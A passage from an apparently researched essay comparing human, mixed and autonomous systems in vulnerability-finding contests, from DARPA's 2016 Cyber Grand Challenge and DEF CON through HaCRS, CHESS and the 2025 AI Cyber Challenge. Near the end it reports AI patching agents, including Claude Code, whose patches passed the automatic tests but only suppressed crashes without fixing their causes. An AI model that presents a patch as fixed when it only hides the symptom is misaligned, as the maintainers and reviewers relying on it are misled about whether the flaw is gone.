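Team Shellphish's estimate for doing nothing is lower than fuzyll's because the team assumed that once an attack had worked against anyone, it would keep working against the idle system for as long as the challenge was in play.

Selective patching did well because of the scoring formula. fuzyll's totals imply that an attack succeeded in 259 of the 1,422 combinations of challenge and round. A system that never attacked could have scored at most 268,000 by installing a flawless patch for all 82 challenges, but could have reached 280,400 if it had somehow patched only the 20 that opponents exploited. Price and colleagues agree that patching in response to attacks would have scored more than patching in advance. However, Team Shellphish found it very hard to detect successful attacks automatically, and under its winning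 policy it avoided the problem by assuming that opponents would soon copy its own exploits.

These calculations have weaknesses. fuzyll points out that some attacks may have failed only because every opponent had already patched, and would have worked against an idle system. There was also measurement error. All the systems should have had the same availability before anybody could have patched a new challenge, but Mechanical Phish averaged 0.982 and Jima 0.999. If fuzyll's idle system had lost 1.8% of its points this way throughout, it would have finished just behind Mechanical Phish. The idle system's third place is therefore uncertain, but most of the finalists clearly gained little or nothing by playing.

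That limits what DARPA proved. The machines found, exploited and patched flaws in unfamiliar programs within minutes, without human help. But the programs were small and ran on a very simple operating system, the machines failed to exploit three-quarters of the challenges, and their defences often lost them more points than they saved.

A person could probably also have helped a good deal during the final without finding any flaws. An operator might have restarted Mayhem, or noticed after a few hours that attacks were rare and told Mechanical Phish to stop patching. One programming error prevented Mechanical Phish from exploiting crashes in any challenge made of several programs, and another stopped it from analysing network traffic after round 15. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say people can normally handle overloaded servers and similar problems quite easily. Better software could make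 most of these corrections too, so they are not evidence of a lasting human advantage.

### Mayhem enters DEF CON

DEF CON is a large annual hacking convention in Las Vegas, and its capture-the-flag contest is among the most prestigious in the world. The organisers, LegitBS, had promised the winner of DARPA's final a place in the 2016 contest. Before it began, Walker said that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

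LegitBS adapted the whole contest so that a machine could take part. All the programs ran on DECREE. Teams normally control their own servers and attack their opponents' directly, but this time everyone sent patches and attacks to a central scoring system, as in DARPA's final. Patches were again public, and patching a program took it out of service for a round, as before.

LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) lists 15 teams. These are the top three and the bottom six:

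| Place | Team | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPP | 113,555 |
| 2 | b1o0p | 98,891 |
| 3 | DEFKOR | 97,468 |
| 10 | Shellphish | 78,044 |
| 11 | 9447 | 77,722 |
| 12 | Dragon Sector | 75,320 |
| 13 | !SpamAndHex | 73,993 |
| 14 | 侍 | 73,368 |
| 15 | Mayhem | 72,047 |

The organisers recalculated these scores after the event because their system had failed to rerun submitted attacks in later rounds.

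Mayhem finished 1,321 points behind the team above it, a gap of less than 2%. The winning team, PPP, scored 58% more than Mayhem. Brumley says Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days, and LegitBS confirms that it overtook human teams many times.

Even these percentages are hard to interpret. In DARPA's final, an idle system would have scored about 96% of the winner's total. The DEF CON table has no idle entrant, so it doesn't show how many of Mayhem's 72,047 points came from hacking and how many it would have earned by keeping its original programs running.

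### What favoured each side

The format helped Mayhem most. Its builders had been working with DECREE for years, and a normal DEF CON contest would have included operating systems and types of problems that Mayhem could not handle.

The choice of programs favoured the human teams. On *The Hacker Mind Podcast* (Vamosi), produced by ForAllSecure, the captain of PPP recalls that DEF CON used about a dozen programs, all very hard. DARPA's final had 82, mostly of easy or medium difficulty, in a much shorter time. The ability to examine many programs at once helps a machine less when there are only a dozen, because a team of experts can study each one closely.

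The human teams also had a year to prepare after LegitBS announced the format, and as fuzyll noted at the time, they knew exactly which system to build tools for. PPP was especially well prepared. Like Mayhem, it came from Carnegie Mellon. Brumley was its faculty mentor, and its captain had worked on the Cyber Grand Challenge for two years.

Mayhem also had technical problems. DARPA feared leaks and would not share its contest software, so LegitBS had to write its own version, which nobody could test properly with Mayhem beforehand. LegitBS's version swapped the sender and receiver in the records of network traffic that teams received, so an attack by PPP on Mayhem appeared as an attack by Mayhem on PPP. PPP's members soon noticed the mistake and reversed the labels. Mayhem could not interpret the records, so it could not learn from its opponents' attacks, which are often the quickest way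 to find a flaw in a hard program.

The rules at DEF CON allowed people to work on Mayhem. Alexandre Rebert, a co-founder of ForAllSecure, spent much of one night during the contest correcting the traffic problem, and Mayhem then found a few more crashes. To him, this showed the value of having people involved. Mayhem therefore did not play entirely alone, although no person chose its attacks or patches, as far as the players' accounts show.

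Mayhem was sometimes better than the experts at a particular task. PPP had found a flaw that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place, but its members thought it would be too troublesome to exploit. Mayhem exploited it in several stages, scrambling the program's stored variables and then using the flaw again. Another member of PPP remembers a teammate, the well-known hacker George Hotz, struggling to exploit a bug when Mayhem suddenly used the same bug against them.

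### People with tools, and one machine

None of the 14 human teams worked entirely by hand. PPP had written programs to automate part of its analysis, including a small fuzzer that resembled Mayhem's but did less. The team also copied some of Mayhem's patches. Copying a rival's patch was normally risky, because several teams in DARPA's final had hidden back doors in theirs, but PPP's members knew how Mayhem worked and trusted that its patches contained none. PPP won the contest, and some of its points may have come from using Mayhem's patches.

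Shellphish ran its automated system, Mechanical Phish, alongside its human players. The system used the inputs people gave a program as starting points for its own search for vulnerabilities. More than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the system building on human input.

In 2016, expert teams with automated tools beat the best available autonomous system in an attack-defence contest built around that system's format. Mayhem's last place is weak evidence on its own, because an entrant as good as the others would finish last of 15 about 7% of the time. The traffic fault could also easily explain the 1,321 points between Mayhem and 14th place, but it is much less likely to explain the 41,508 points between Mayhem and PPP. The strongest human teams were almost certainly better than Mayhem at hard problems of this kind, although one contest with a faulty entrant can't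 show by how much.

No team played without tools, so the match does not show whether people would have won without them. It also does not show how much people added to their own team's machine, because PPP's fuzzer did not enter separately. The fuzzer would probably have done badly alone, which suggests that PPP's people contributed a great deal.

Shellphish is the more interesting case because its machine could play a whole contest by itself. The combined team scored 5,997 points more than Mayhem, which had beaten Mechanical Phish in DARPA's final. That is consistent with a large human contribution, but neither Mechanical Phish nor Shellphish's people played at DEF CON alone. Rebert raised the same difficulty about mixed teams in general, asking whether they do well because of the people or the system. Shellphish's researchers have since begun to study the question by having a machine direct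 the search and hand small tasks to people.

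## Human help for automated bug-finding systems

Some members of Shellphish thought a cyber reasoning system would find more flaws if it could request human help when it stopped making progress. They added this feature to Mechanical Phish, their entry in DARPA's 2016 final, and named the result HaCRS, for human-assisted cyber reasoning system. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Weissbacher and colleagues, 2017) compares HaCRS with the same machine working alone and with people working alone, two baselines that were missing from Shellphish's result at DEF CON.

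### Where the machine got stuck

Mechanical Phish looked for flaws by combining fuzzing with symbolic execution. A fuzzer needs a starting input, and without human help Mechanical Phish used the word "fuzz". Neither method used information about what a program was for.

One of the test programs takes pizza orders, and the customer has to choose a crust, then cheese, then toppings. Random changes to the input "fuzz" are unlikely to produce a valid order. Symbolic execution tries small variations on paths the fuzzer has already found, so it also has trouble with a long series of sensible choices. The automated methods reached 19% of this program's code, while people reached 52%.

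### What the helpers did

HaCRS gave people only one kind of task, finding an input that made a program run code no earlier input had reached. Each helper got a short description of the program, examples of earlier sessions and a terminal to type in. The system suggested words to try, listed program messages that no one had yet triggered, and showed a score for the new code reached. Helpers didn't have to read code or know what a vulnerability was.

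The fuzzer then altered the helpers' inputs. In a tic-tac-toe program, for instance, people quickly won a round and typed "PLAY AGAIN". HaCRS changed this to "START OVER", which crashed the program. The automated methods never reached this flaw on their own because they never won a round. The people hadn't found it either, but their inputs got the fuzzer close enough to find it.

Most of the helpers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They needed a success rate above 95% on the site but no knowledge of computer science. 183 of them completed 802 tasks for $1 to $4 each, plus a small bonus, and the researchers spent about $1,100. Five computer professionals with no background in security or program analysis also helped with 23 of the programs.

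### Twenty more programs

The researchers used 85 of the 250 programs that DARPA produced for the Cyber Grand Challenge. All 85 used text that a person could read and type, and each contained at least one flaw. Every configuration had eight hours.

| Configuration | Programs crashed | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers alone | 0 | 47% |
| Workers and professionals | 1 | 47% |
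| Fuzzing alone | 28 | 43% |
| Fuzzing and symbolic execution (Mechanical Phish) | 36 | 45% |
| Fuzzing and people | 48 | 52% |
| Fuzzing, symbolic execution and people (HaCRS) | 56 | 53% |

Human help raised the number of programs HaCRS crashed from 36 to 56, an increase of more than half. The combination also had synergy, since people alone crashed at most one program. People added 20 programs whether or not the system used symbolic execution, the more advanced automated method, which itself added eight with or without human help. This suggests that the helpers were not just duplicating its work.

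A draft of Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues (2017) describes a more controlled test on two programs, a lyrics database and a calculator. The researchers ran the same fuzzer for an hour starting from people's inputs and for an hour starting from automatically generated ones. It crashed both programs when it started from people's inputs, but neither from the generated ones.

However, the choice of programs favoured people, because the researchers left out programs that a person could not easily type into. People also read descriptions of the programs, which the automated methods did not use. The main experiment counted crashes rather than exploits, and Mechanical Phish had failed to turn most of its crashes into exploits in 2016. The 20 extra programs are good evidence that people helped the machine of that time explore text-based software, but they don't show how many more attacks it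 could have carried out.

The best worker completed 67 tasks and contributed to eight crashes that the machine alone had missed, while the average worker contributed to 0.1. The professionals barely changed the overall figures, but they supplied only 115 of the more than 21,000 inputs. They found one flaw without any automation, by creating a variable with a blank name. Judging from emails to the researchers, more technical helpers tended to get frustrated and give up sooner, perhaps because the instructions were so simple. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what security experts could have added.

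### Who asks whom

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues divide the work into three roles: setting a task, carrying it out and judging the result. This makes it easier to see how HaCRS differs from a centaur:

| | Sets the tasks | Carries them out | Judges the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur in chess | Person | Mainly the engine | Person |
| Security analyst using a fuzzer | Person | Machine | Person |
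| HaCRS | Machine | Machine, with people's help when it is stuck | Machine |
| Cyber Grand Challenge finalist | Machine | Machine | Machine |

In HaCRS, the machine runs the search and prompts a person for help, whereas in a centaur team a person consults the machine and then decides. The person helping HaCRS cannot override it, and so cannot reject its good decisions, which is the main way people harm a strong machine. A worker who typed something useless did no such harm, because the system ran the input, detected that it reached no new code and carried on. Slow workers did little damage for the same reason.

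Human help for automated bug-finding depends on a quick, reliable way to check people's suggestions. A computer can detect within moments whether an input has reached new code or crashed a program. Chess has no equivalent test for a single move. The obvious check is the engine's own evaluation, which doesn't help if the person thinks that evaluation is wrong.

When the machine asks for help, different skills also become useful. The human in a centaur team must recognise when the engine is mistaken, while a HaCRS worker needed only everyday knowledge, such as how to order a pizza. But people can then help only with the tasks the machine gives them. Mechanical Phish lost many points in the 2016 final by patching too much, and requests for new inputs would not have prompted a worker to point this out. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues suggested, but did not test, having people also advise on strategy,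 check patches and help turn crashes into exploits.

### DARPA's CHESS programme

In April 2018 DARPA announced a much larger effort, Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security, or CHESS. According to DARPA's *Applying Computer-Human Collaboration to Accelerate Detection of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2018), an expert needed hundreds or thousands of hours to find each new vulnerability, and automated tools could handle only a few types without human help. DARPA wanted systems that could find and patch the other types too. These systems also had to work with people of all skill levels, including those who had never hacked anything, according to DARPA's programme page.

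The plan had five parts:

1. Study how expert hackers reason about software, and use the findings to design better ways for people and computers to communicate.
2. Build tools that find and patch flaws, and that identify "information gaps" a person could fill.
3. Create realistic programs with vulnerabilities for testing the systems.
4. Measure how well existing tools and methods do, as a baseline.
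5. Run the evaluations, combine the components and pass the finished system to users.

DARPA scheduled 42 months of work in three phases, with more complex software in each.

Two of the HaCRS researchers, Ruoyu Wang and Yan Shoshitaishvili, helped lead CHECRS, a CHESS project with $11.7 million in funding. Arizona State University's *ASU researchers add human ingenuity to automated security tool* introduces the project by calling a centaur the world's top chess player, although nobody had shown that centaurs were better than the engines of the time. CHECRS would hand tasks to people and work on something else while it waited. Its researchers also wanted it to learn from people's answers so that it could eventually do those tasks itself. If that had worked, people would have contributed less.

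CHESS also funded tools that people consult in the traditional way. Galois' *MATE* combines a program's structure and the movement of its data into a single searchable map. An analyst can ask, for example, whether a user's input can reach a certain part of memory without passing through a safety check. In practice, MATE needs the source code, and its analysis of a large program can take hours. Another project, *Cognitive Aid for Vulnerability Analysis (CAVA)*, studied the analysts, including their expertise and confidence as they worked.

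*ACES Phase I* (2021), by Cromulence, the company that wrote the test programs, reports the results of the first phase. In August 2020, six teams using the CHESS system and a control team of experienced vulnerability researchers looked for flaws in 15 new programs. Three of the CHESS teams had the source code, and the other three had only the compiled programs. The control team had source code for eight of the 15. Teams had to prove each flaw with a working attack.

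| | Control team | Six CHESS teams together |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs submitted | 20 | 22 |
| Proofs accepted | 14 | 12 |
| Programs with an accepted proof | 11 | 5 |

The totals of 14 and 12 make the results look closer than they were, because eight of the CHESS teams' 12 proofs were for the same program. The CHESS teams proved flaws in five programs, and the control team proved flaws in all five as well. However, one CHESS team found a flaw that the control team missed, in a login check that let users in if they sent badly formatted credentials.

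This was a poor start for the CHESS system, but it doesn't show that human help was useless. Some of the system's components could not handle the way certain test programs received data, and the CHESS teams logged less than an hour each on two of the 15 programs. A more serious problem for measuring the human contribution is that the system never ran without people. The control team wasn't a purely human baseline either, since its members could use their own tools.

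Cromulence planned harder tests for the second phase, with open-source software and programs written in JavaScript. DARPA now lists the programme as complete. The published scores from 2020 cover only the first of its three phases, so they can't show whether the system later caught up with the experts.

### Language models take over the helpers' job

In 2017, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues expected automation to replace their human helpers eventually, but could not say what form that automation would take. Language models now do the task that HaCRS gave people, which was to work out what kind of input a program expects and provide it.

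*Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 papers on human involvement in fuzzing and describes several systems that use language models instead of people. One of them, ChatAFL, extracts the rules of a network protocol from its official documentation and writes new messages when the fuzzer stops making progress. HaCRS workers did a very similar job. When a fuzzer gets stuck, another system, G2Fuzz, writes programs that generate images, audio files or PDFs, which Mechanical Turk workers could hardly have typed by hand.

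Language models are replacing both experts and casual helpers. Specialists used to write formal descriptions of complicated file formats so that a fuzzer could produce valid files. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes a method in which a model reads ordinary documentation or examples and writes a Python program to produce such files. *SeedAIchemy* (2025) uses a model to write web searches that find good starting files. A model's bad suggestions, like those of HaCRS's workers, do little harm because the system discards files that reach no new code.

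Yu and colleagues still recommend keeping people involved, because models sometimes produce inputs that are invalid or too similar to each other. They reviewed papers published up to 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

*AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between people and a model. It concerns hints that experts add to a program's source code to define what the fuzzer counts as progress. In a maze game, for example, a fuzzer may quickly run all the code for moving around, and then it cannot detect whether a new move has brought the player closer to the exit. If a hint records the player's position, each new square counts as progress.

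Vadayath and colleagues first had a language model write hints for the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, for which earlier researchers had written their own. The two sets of hints were about equally good overall. Across 18 levels, the fuzzer took 0.96 times as long (geometric mean) with the model's hints as with the human ones, and it was faster with the model's hints on nine levels and slower on the other nine. The ratio varied widely between levels, from 0.34 to 4.34, though each set of hints had only three runs per level.

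The second experiment used known bugs in real software. With the model's hints, the fuzzer found 16 bugs faster and 18 more slowly than it did without hints. Hints written by human experts gave similar results, so neither kind clearly helped with these bugs.

Vadayath and colleagues found that hints could make the fuzzer spend too much time in one part of a program. With hints, it reached the site of one bug about 4 million times before triggering the bug. By the end of the 24-hour run it had reached the site almost 64 million times, but had found nothing else new there. Advice can therefore do harm even when it doesn't override the machine, because it can take computing time away from more useful work.

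None of these studies repeats the HaCRS experiment with a language model in place of the workers. A full repeat would run the machine alone, with a model, with people, and with both. Comparing the last setup with the model-only one would show whether people still add anything. Casual helpers would probably add very little on the original 85 programs, since a current model can easily do tasks such as ordering a pizza or winning at tic-tac-toe. Experts might still help on harder software, but the 2017 experiment can't be used to estimate how much.

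Shellphish no longer relied on human helpers in DARPA's next contest. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research contributed to the team's 2025 entry, ARTIPHISHELL, describes it as autonomous. One of its components, Grammar Guy, uses language models, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025).

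## The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest with no people in it

Shellphish's ARTIPHISHELL was one of seven systems in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for advanced health research. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair flaws in real open-source software by themselves, with the help of language models. Once the final began, "human interaction was strictly prohibited", writes Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016 had the same rule.

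### Planted flaws in real software

The 2016 finalists analysed small programs written for the contest. This time the organisers took established projects, such as the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and hid new flaws in them. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final using the organisers' records and the code of all seven systems. They counted 63 planted flaws in 48 scored challenges, drawn from 24 projects of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand so that language models could not have seen them in training.

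In 16 challenges, the flaws could be anywhere in the project, and the systems had 12 hours. In the other 32, the systems received a recent change to the code and had six hours to find flaws it introduced. The final lasted about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

The projects came with harnesses, small programs that feed an input to one part of the software. To prove a flaw, a system submitted an input that made a harness crash or fail in some other way, such as running out of memory. Unlike the 2016 finalists, it didn't have to take control of the program or read secret data.

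| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof that a flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether a warning from a code-checking tool is right | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking the submissions about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Proofs, patches and verdicts earned the full amount if they arrived immediately and half of it at the deadline. The organisers then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy factor, which Team Atlanta, the winner, gives as

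$$1 - (1 - r)^4$$

where $r$ is the share of submissions that were correct. This was forgiving. A system that was right half the time lost only about 6% of its points, although a wrong patch could also make a bundle count against it.

Unlike in an attack-defence contest, the systems did not attack one another, and each worked on its own copy of the projects. The organisers tested every patch against the proofs from all seven teams, which is stricter than testing it against one team's proof, but none of those proofs came from an attacker who had studied the patch. They also checked the patches by hand after the contest, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winner's patching system. The results therefore show how well the systems repaired software, but not how well it would resist an opponent who adapts.

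### How ATLANTIS handled a challenge

Team Atlanta brought together researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, describe how their system worked:

1. A central server received each challenge and started a separate manager program for it, so that a failure in one challenge would not stop the others.
2. The manager compiled the project and divided its budget. Patching received 25% of the money for language models, and two bug-finding systems received 37.5% each. The manager could use roughly 1,500 processor cores for a whole project, or 3,000 for the shorter task of checking a change.
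3. The two bug-finding systems ran in parallel. One specialised in the project's programming language, C or Java, and the other handled both. They ran fuzzers, while language models read the code and wrote scripts to generate inputs in the format it expected.
4. When a system reported a crash, the manager ran the input again to confirm it. If the task was to check a change, the manager also made sure that the input did not crash the older version. It discarded duplicates by comparing the function calls that led to each crash.
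5. The manager submitted the proof and sent it to several patching agents, which looked for the cause and proposed repairs. They rebuilt the program with each repair, ran the crashing input again and ran the project's own tests. The search stopped when one agent had a patch that passed.
6. The manager tested the patch once more and submitted it in a bundle with the proof and any matching warning.

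The surviving, incomplete logs record 1,003 candidate proofs, 118 of which passed the organisers' automatic checks. ATLANTIS submitted 47 patches, and 41 passed those checks. The bug-finding system that handled both languages produced about 71% of the results.

### A system that relied more on language models

Theori, a security company whose team finished third, gave language models a much larger role. Its system, RoboDuck, first used language models and a conventional code analyser to list suspected flaws. A model then estimated how likely each was to be real. For the promising ones, one agent looked for an input that would reach the suspect code, and another tried to trigger the flaw. Both could use a debugger to see what the program was doing. RoboDuck also ran ordinary fuzzers, as every finalist did.

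The two teams disagreed most about patching without proof. RoboDuck could patch a flaw it had failed to trigger, but it first waited at least 45 minutes and took its earlier success into account. ATLANTIS could have done the same, but its builders decided against it after much debate.

RoboDuck earned the most points of any system for proofs in Java, and Team Atlanta credits it with three correct patches for flaws it had not proved. But only 32% of its patches were correct, compared with 84% for ATLANTIS. Most of the wrong ones came in bursts on one or two challenges, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that RoboDuck submitted many versions of the same repair. Theori lost 16.3 points under the accuracy rule, just enough to drop it from second place to third.

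### What the seven systems achieved

| Team | Score | Planted flaws found | Points for patches | Correct submissions | Spending in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 171.1 | 91% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 101.2 | 89% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 110.3 | 44% | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 77.6 | 54% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 54.3 | 95% | $57,800 |
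| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 14.2 | 89% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 5.4 | 43% | $7,800 |

Together the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first announced that there were 70 planted flaws but later corrected the number to 63, according to an editor's note to its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The correction raises the share found from 77% to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%. The best single system, ATLANTIS, found 43 flaws, or 68% of the corrected total.

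The semifinal in August 2024 gives an earlier point of comparison. The figures come from Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that the programme's manager showed at the award ceremony:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Patched as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
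| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The systems got better at both finding and patching flaws between the semifinal and the final, with the larger improvement in finding them. In the semifinal, a system could earn points for a patch only if it had itself proved the flaw existed, but the organisers dropped that rule for the final. The finalists also had newer language models and another year of development, with $2 million each to pay for it. The comparison can't show how much each of these changes contributed.

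The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA originally counted 18 found and 11 patched, including one found flaw that the project's maintainers had found and fixed in parallel. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 found and 12 patched, in ten projects. Most of the Java flaws let an input exhaust a program's memory or overflow its stack, which can stop a service but doesn't necessarily let an attacker take it over. Finding unplanted flaws is still strong evidence that the systems could do useful work outside the contest.

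According to Carney, DARPA's best-known figure, about $152 per task, is the cost of one successful task of any kind, including a proof or a verdict on a warning, though it is easily mistaken for the cost of repairing a flaw. If it is the total spending of $359,000 divided by the number of successful tasks, there were around 2,360 of them, far more than the number of flaws. Duplicates would explain much of the difference, since Lacrosse alone produced over 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and patched 19 flaws, or about $2,100 per repaired flaw, excluding the cost of building the system. That is still cheap for specialised work, but almost 14 times DARPA's figure.

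### Reliability mattered more than technique

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability accounts for most of the differences in score. ATLANTIS kept scoring throughout the final, while Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then almost stopped scoring, probably because the compiled files for a Wireshark challenge took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug's system found nearly as many flaws as ATLANTIS but earned few points for patches, mainly because of an error in the code that submitted them.

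To avoid changing the harnesses, ATLANTIS skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path. A few hours after submitting the final version, Team Atlanta discovered that the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in the names of projects, so the system might have failed to patch anything. The team corrected the line of code shortly before the deadline, though the projects in the final turned out not to use that prefix.

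Zhang and colleagues also tested how well simple tools could perform under good laboratory conditions. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Two fairly simple patching agents, given proofs of the flaws, correctly repaired 36 between them. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a system that applied these methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

Language models still helped six of the systems each find between 7 and 16 planted flaws that the ordinary fuzzer missed, often by identifying what a recent change had broken or what a complicated file format required. The fuzzer found only 4 of 23 flaws in Java, compared with 30 of 40 in C.

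The study has limits, which its authors mostly acknowledge. They did not run the systems' components separately on equal hardware, so they can't say how much each technique contributed. The logs were too incomplete to explain every system's failures, and the laboratory tests covered only a few tools with estimated budgets. Several authors were members of Team Atlanta or two other finalist teams, and others worked for the company that organised the contest. The authors sent their descriptions of the systems to all seven teams, and three teams confirmed them.

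### No human baseline

The final tested seven systems working alone. No people competed, either with the systems or without them, so the results can't show what a person would have added or whether experts would have done better.

DARPA nevertheless compared the systems with people. In DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), Kathleen Fisher, director of its Information Innovation Office, calls $152 per task "super cheap" compared with the time a person would need, but gives no figure for that time. DARPA's announcement compares the cost with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

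Bounties are a poor substitute for a human baseline. Companies set them partly by how dangerous the flaw is. The amount doesn't show how long the finder worked, and people who searched and found nothing are paid nothing. A bounty usually pays for a report, while the $152 might have paid for a patch or only a verdict on a warning. A fair comparison would give security engineers the same projects, deadlines and tools, then count their correct proofs and patches.

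As in 2016, an operator could probably have helped during the final, for instance by noticing a full disk or a broken submission program, but better engineering could prevent the same failures. People might have a more lasting advantage in finding flaws like the nine planted ones that no system found. Some of these required several steps of cryptographic reasoning, and others were hidden behind simpler faults that stopped the program first. Nobody tested whether experts would have found them in the time allowed.

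### From the contest to working software

All seven teams published their systems' code. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside $1.4 million, up to $200,000 per team, to reward teams for putting the systems to use in critical software. Team Atlanta gave $2 million of its prize money to Georgia Tech, partly to keep ATLANTIS searching open-source projects.

In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that more than six months after the final, the systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams", even though their code had been published. ATLANTIS needed more than 20 cloud machines and depended on a contest environment that no longer existed. Some of the others were easier to run, and Trail of Bits had released a version of its system, Buttercup, that could run on a laptop.

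Chin and colleagues, several of whom had helped build ATLANTIS, adapted three of its bug-finding systems to run on one machine. They searched eight open-source projects, each for 24 hours and with a $50 budget for language models, and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious.

For each bug, a language model wrote a patch, and software checked that the patch stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. Although the system was designed to work without people, the researchers reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to the people who maintain the project for a second review. By the time the researchers published their results, the maintainers had fixed three of the bugs and confirmed a fourth, but had not yet responded to the other six reports.

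### Has human review become the slow step?

Review is slow partly because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested two simple patching agents. One, Anthropic's Claude Code, produced patches that passed all the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but experts rejected its patches for 20 of those flaws. The other agent did slightly worse. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause, for instance by limiting how often a faulty loop could run. One stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

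Each agent's language model cost between $120 and $222 for this experiment. Judging its patches took a person-week of expert work, which costs far more. Most finalists made fewer errors than these simple agents, although Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain made more. ATLANTIS and Buttercup, two of the more accurate systems, still submitted wrong patches 16% and 21% of the time.

At that error rate, a competent reviewer is still worth having. The reviewer in the earlier override example catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of good decisions. If 160 of 1,000 patches are wrong, this reviewer stops 96 of them and rejects 42 good ones. Patch reviewers may have quite different rates, which nobody has measured in these projects.

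More recent tests also support keeping experienced reviewers. In a study that began in May 2026, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious, complicated flaws. They report that few patches closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. They chose difficult flaws and sometimes gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, so the result doesn't describe ordinary repairs, and stronger models have come out since. But the problem had not gone away by October 2026, when Pogorelec reported in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that benchmark scores often fail to distinguish a patch that fixes a bug from one that only stops the crash.

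Maintainers have more to review. Chin and colleagues report that curl closed its bounty programme after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, and that the maintainers of the video software FFmpeg criticised Google for reporting real bugs without supplying patches. A system like ATLANTIS helps with both problems because it sends proof of the bug and a proposed repair. Someone still has to decide whether to accept the repair, and many projects have little money to pay for that work, as *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) points out.

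Companies have begun to filter the reports before maintainers see them. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies, had processed more than 20,000 findings and developed over 2,000 patches by June 2026. It plans to remove duplicates and send reports in batches, and to build repaired versions of affected projects before it makes the flaws public (SC Media, *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes*, 2026).

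The evidence suggests, though only indirectly, that human review is now the slow step for many open-source projects. The six unanswered reports might have been waiting for a reviewer, or the maintainers might have had more urgent work. To find out, somebody would have to record when a system produces each patch, when a person starts reviewing it and when the project accepts it.

Better automatic checks could shorten the wait. In the final, Shellphish's system fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes before submitting the patch, and experts later judged all its patches correct. Zhang and colleagues caution that strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched probably explain much of that record. Shellphish earned less than a third of Team Atlanta's points for patches, so its perfect accuracy may have come partly from submitting fewer patches.

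## Human, mixed and autonomous teams in puzzle hacking contests

The AI Cyber Challenge had no human entrants, but in puzzle contests people, mixed teams and autonomous agents often work on the same challenges at the same time. No opponent interferes, so a machine can also try a challenge again later, with or without a person's help. Puzzle contests are therefore good for measuring what people add to a machine, but most organisers have published only rankings.

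### Twelve agents at a campus contest

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a controlled comparison. In a 24-hour contest on a university campus, 95 players worked on 17 challenges written for the event, so neither the players nor the AI models could have seen the solutions before. The researchers gave the 41 players who joined the study an AI chat assistant that offered three of Anthropic's Claude models. The players had to submit the flags themselves.

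The researchers also ran 12 autonomous agents on the same challenges, pairing each of four agent frameworks with each of the three models. A framework is the software around a model that lets it run commands and keep track of its progress. Each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge, with a spending limit for each attempt. Easy challenges were worth 300 points, medium ones 500 and hard ones 1,000, for a total of 7,700.

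| Entrant | Challenges solved | Score | Place among the human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 and human hints | 14 | 5,700 | First |
| The same agent alone | 12 | 4,900 | Second |
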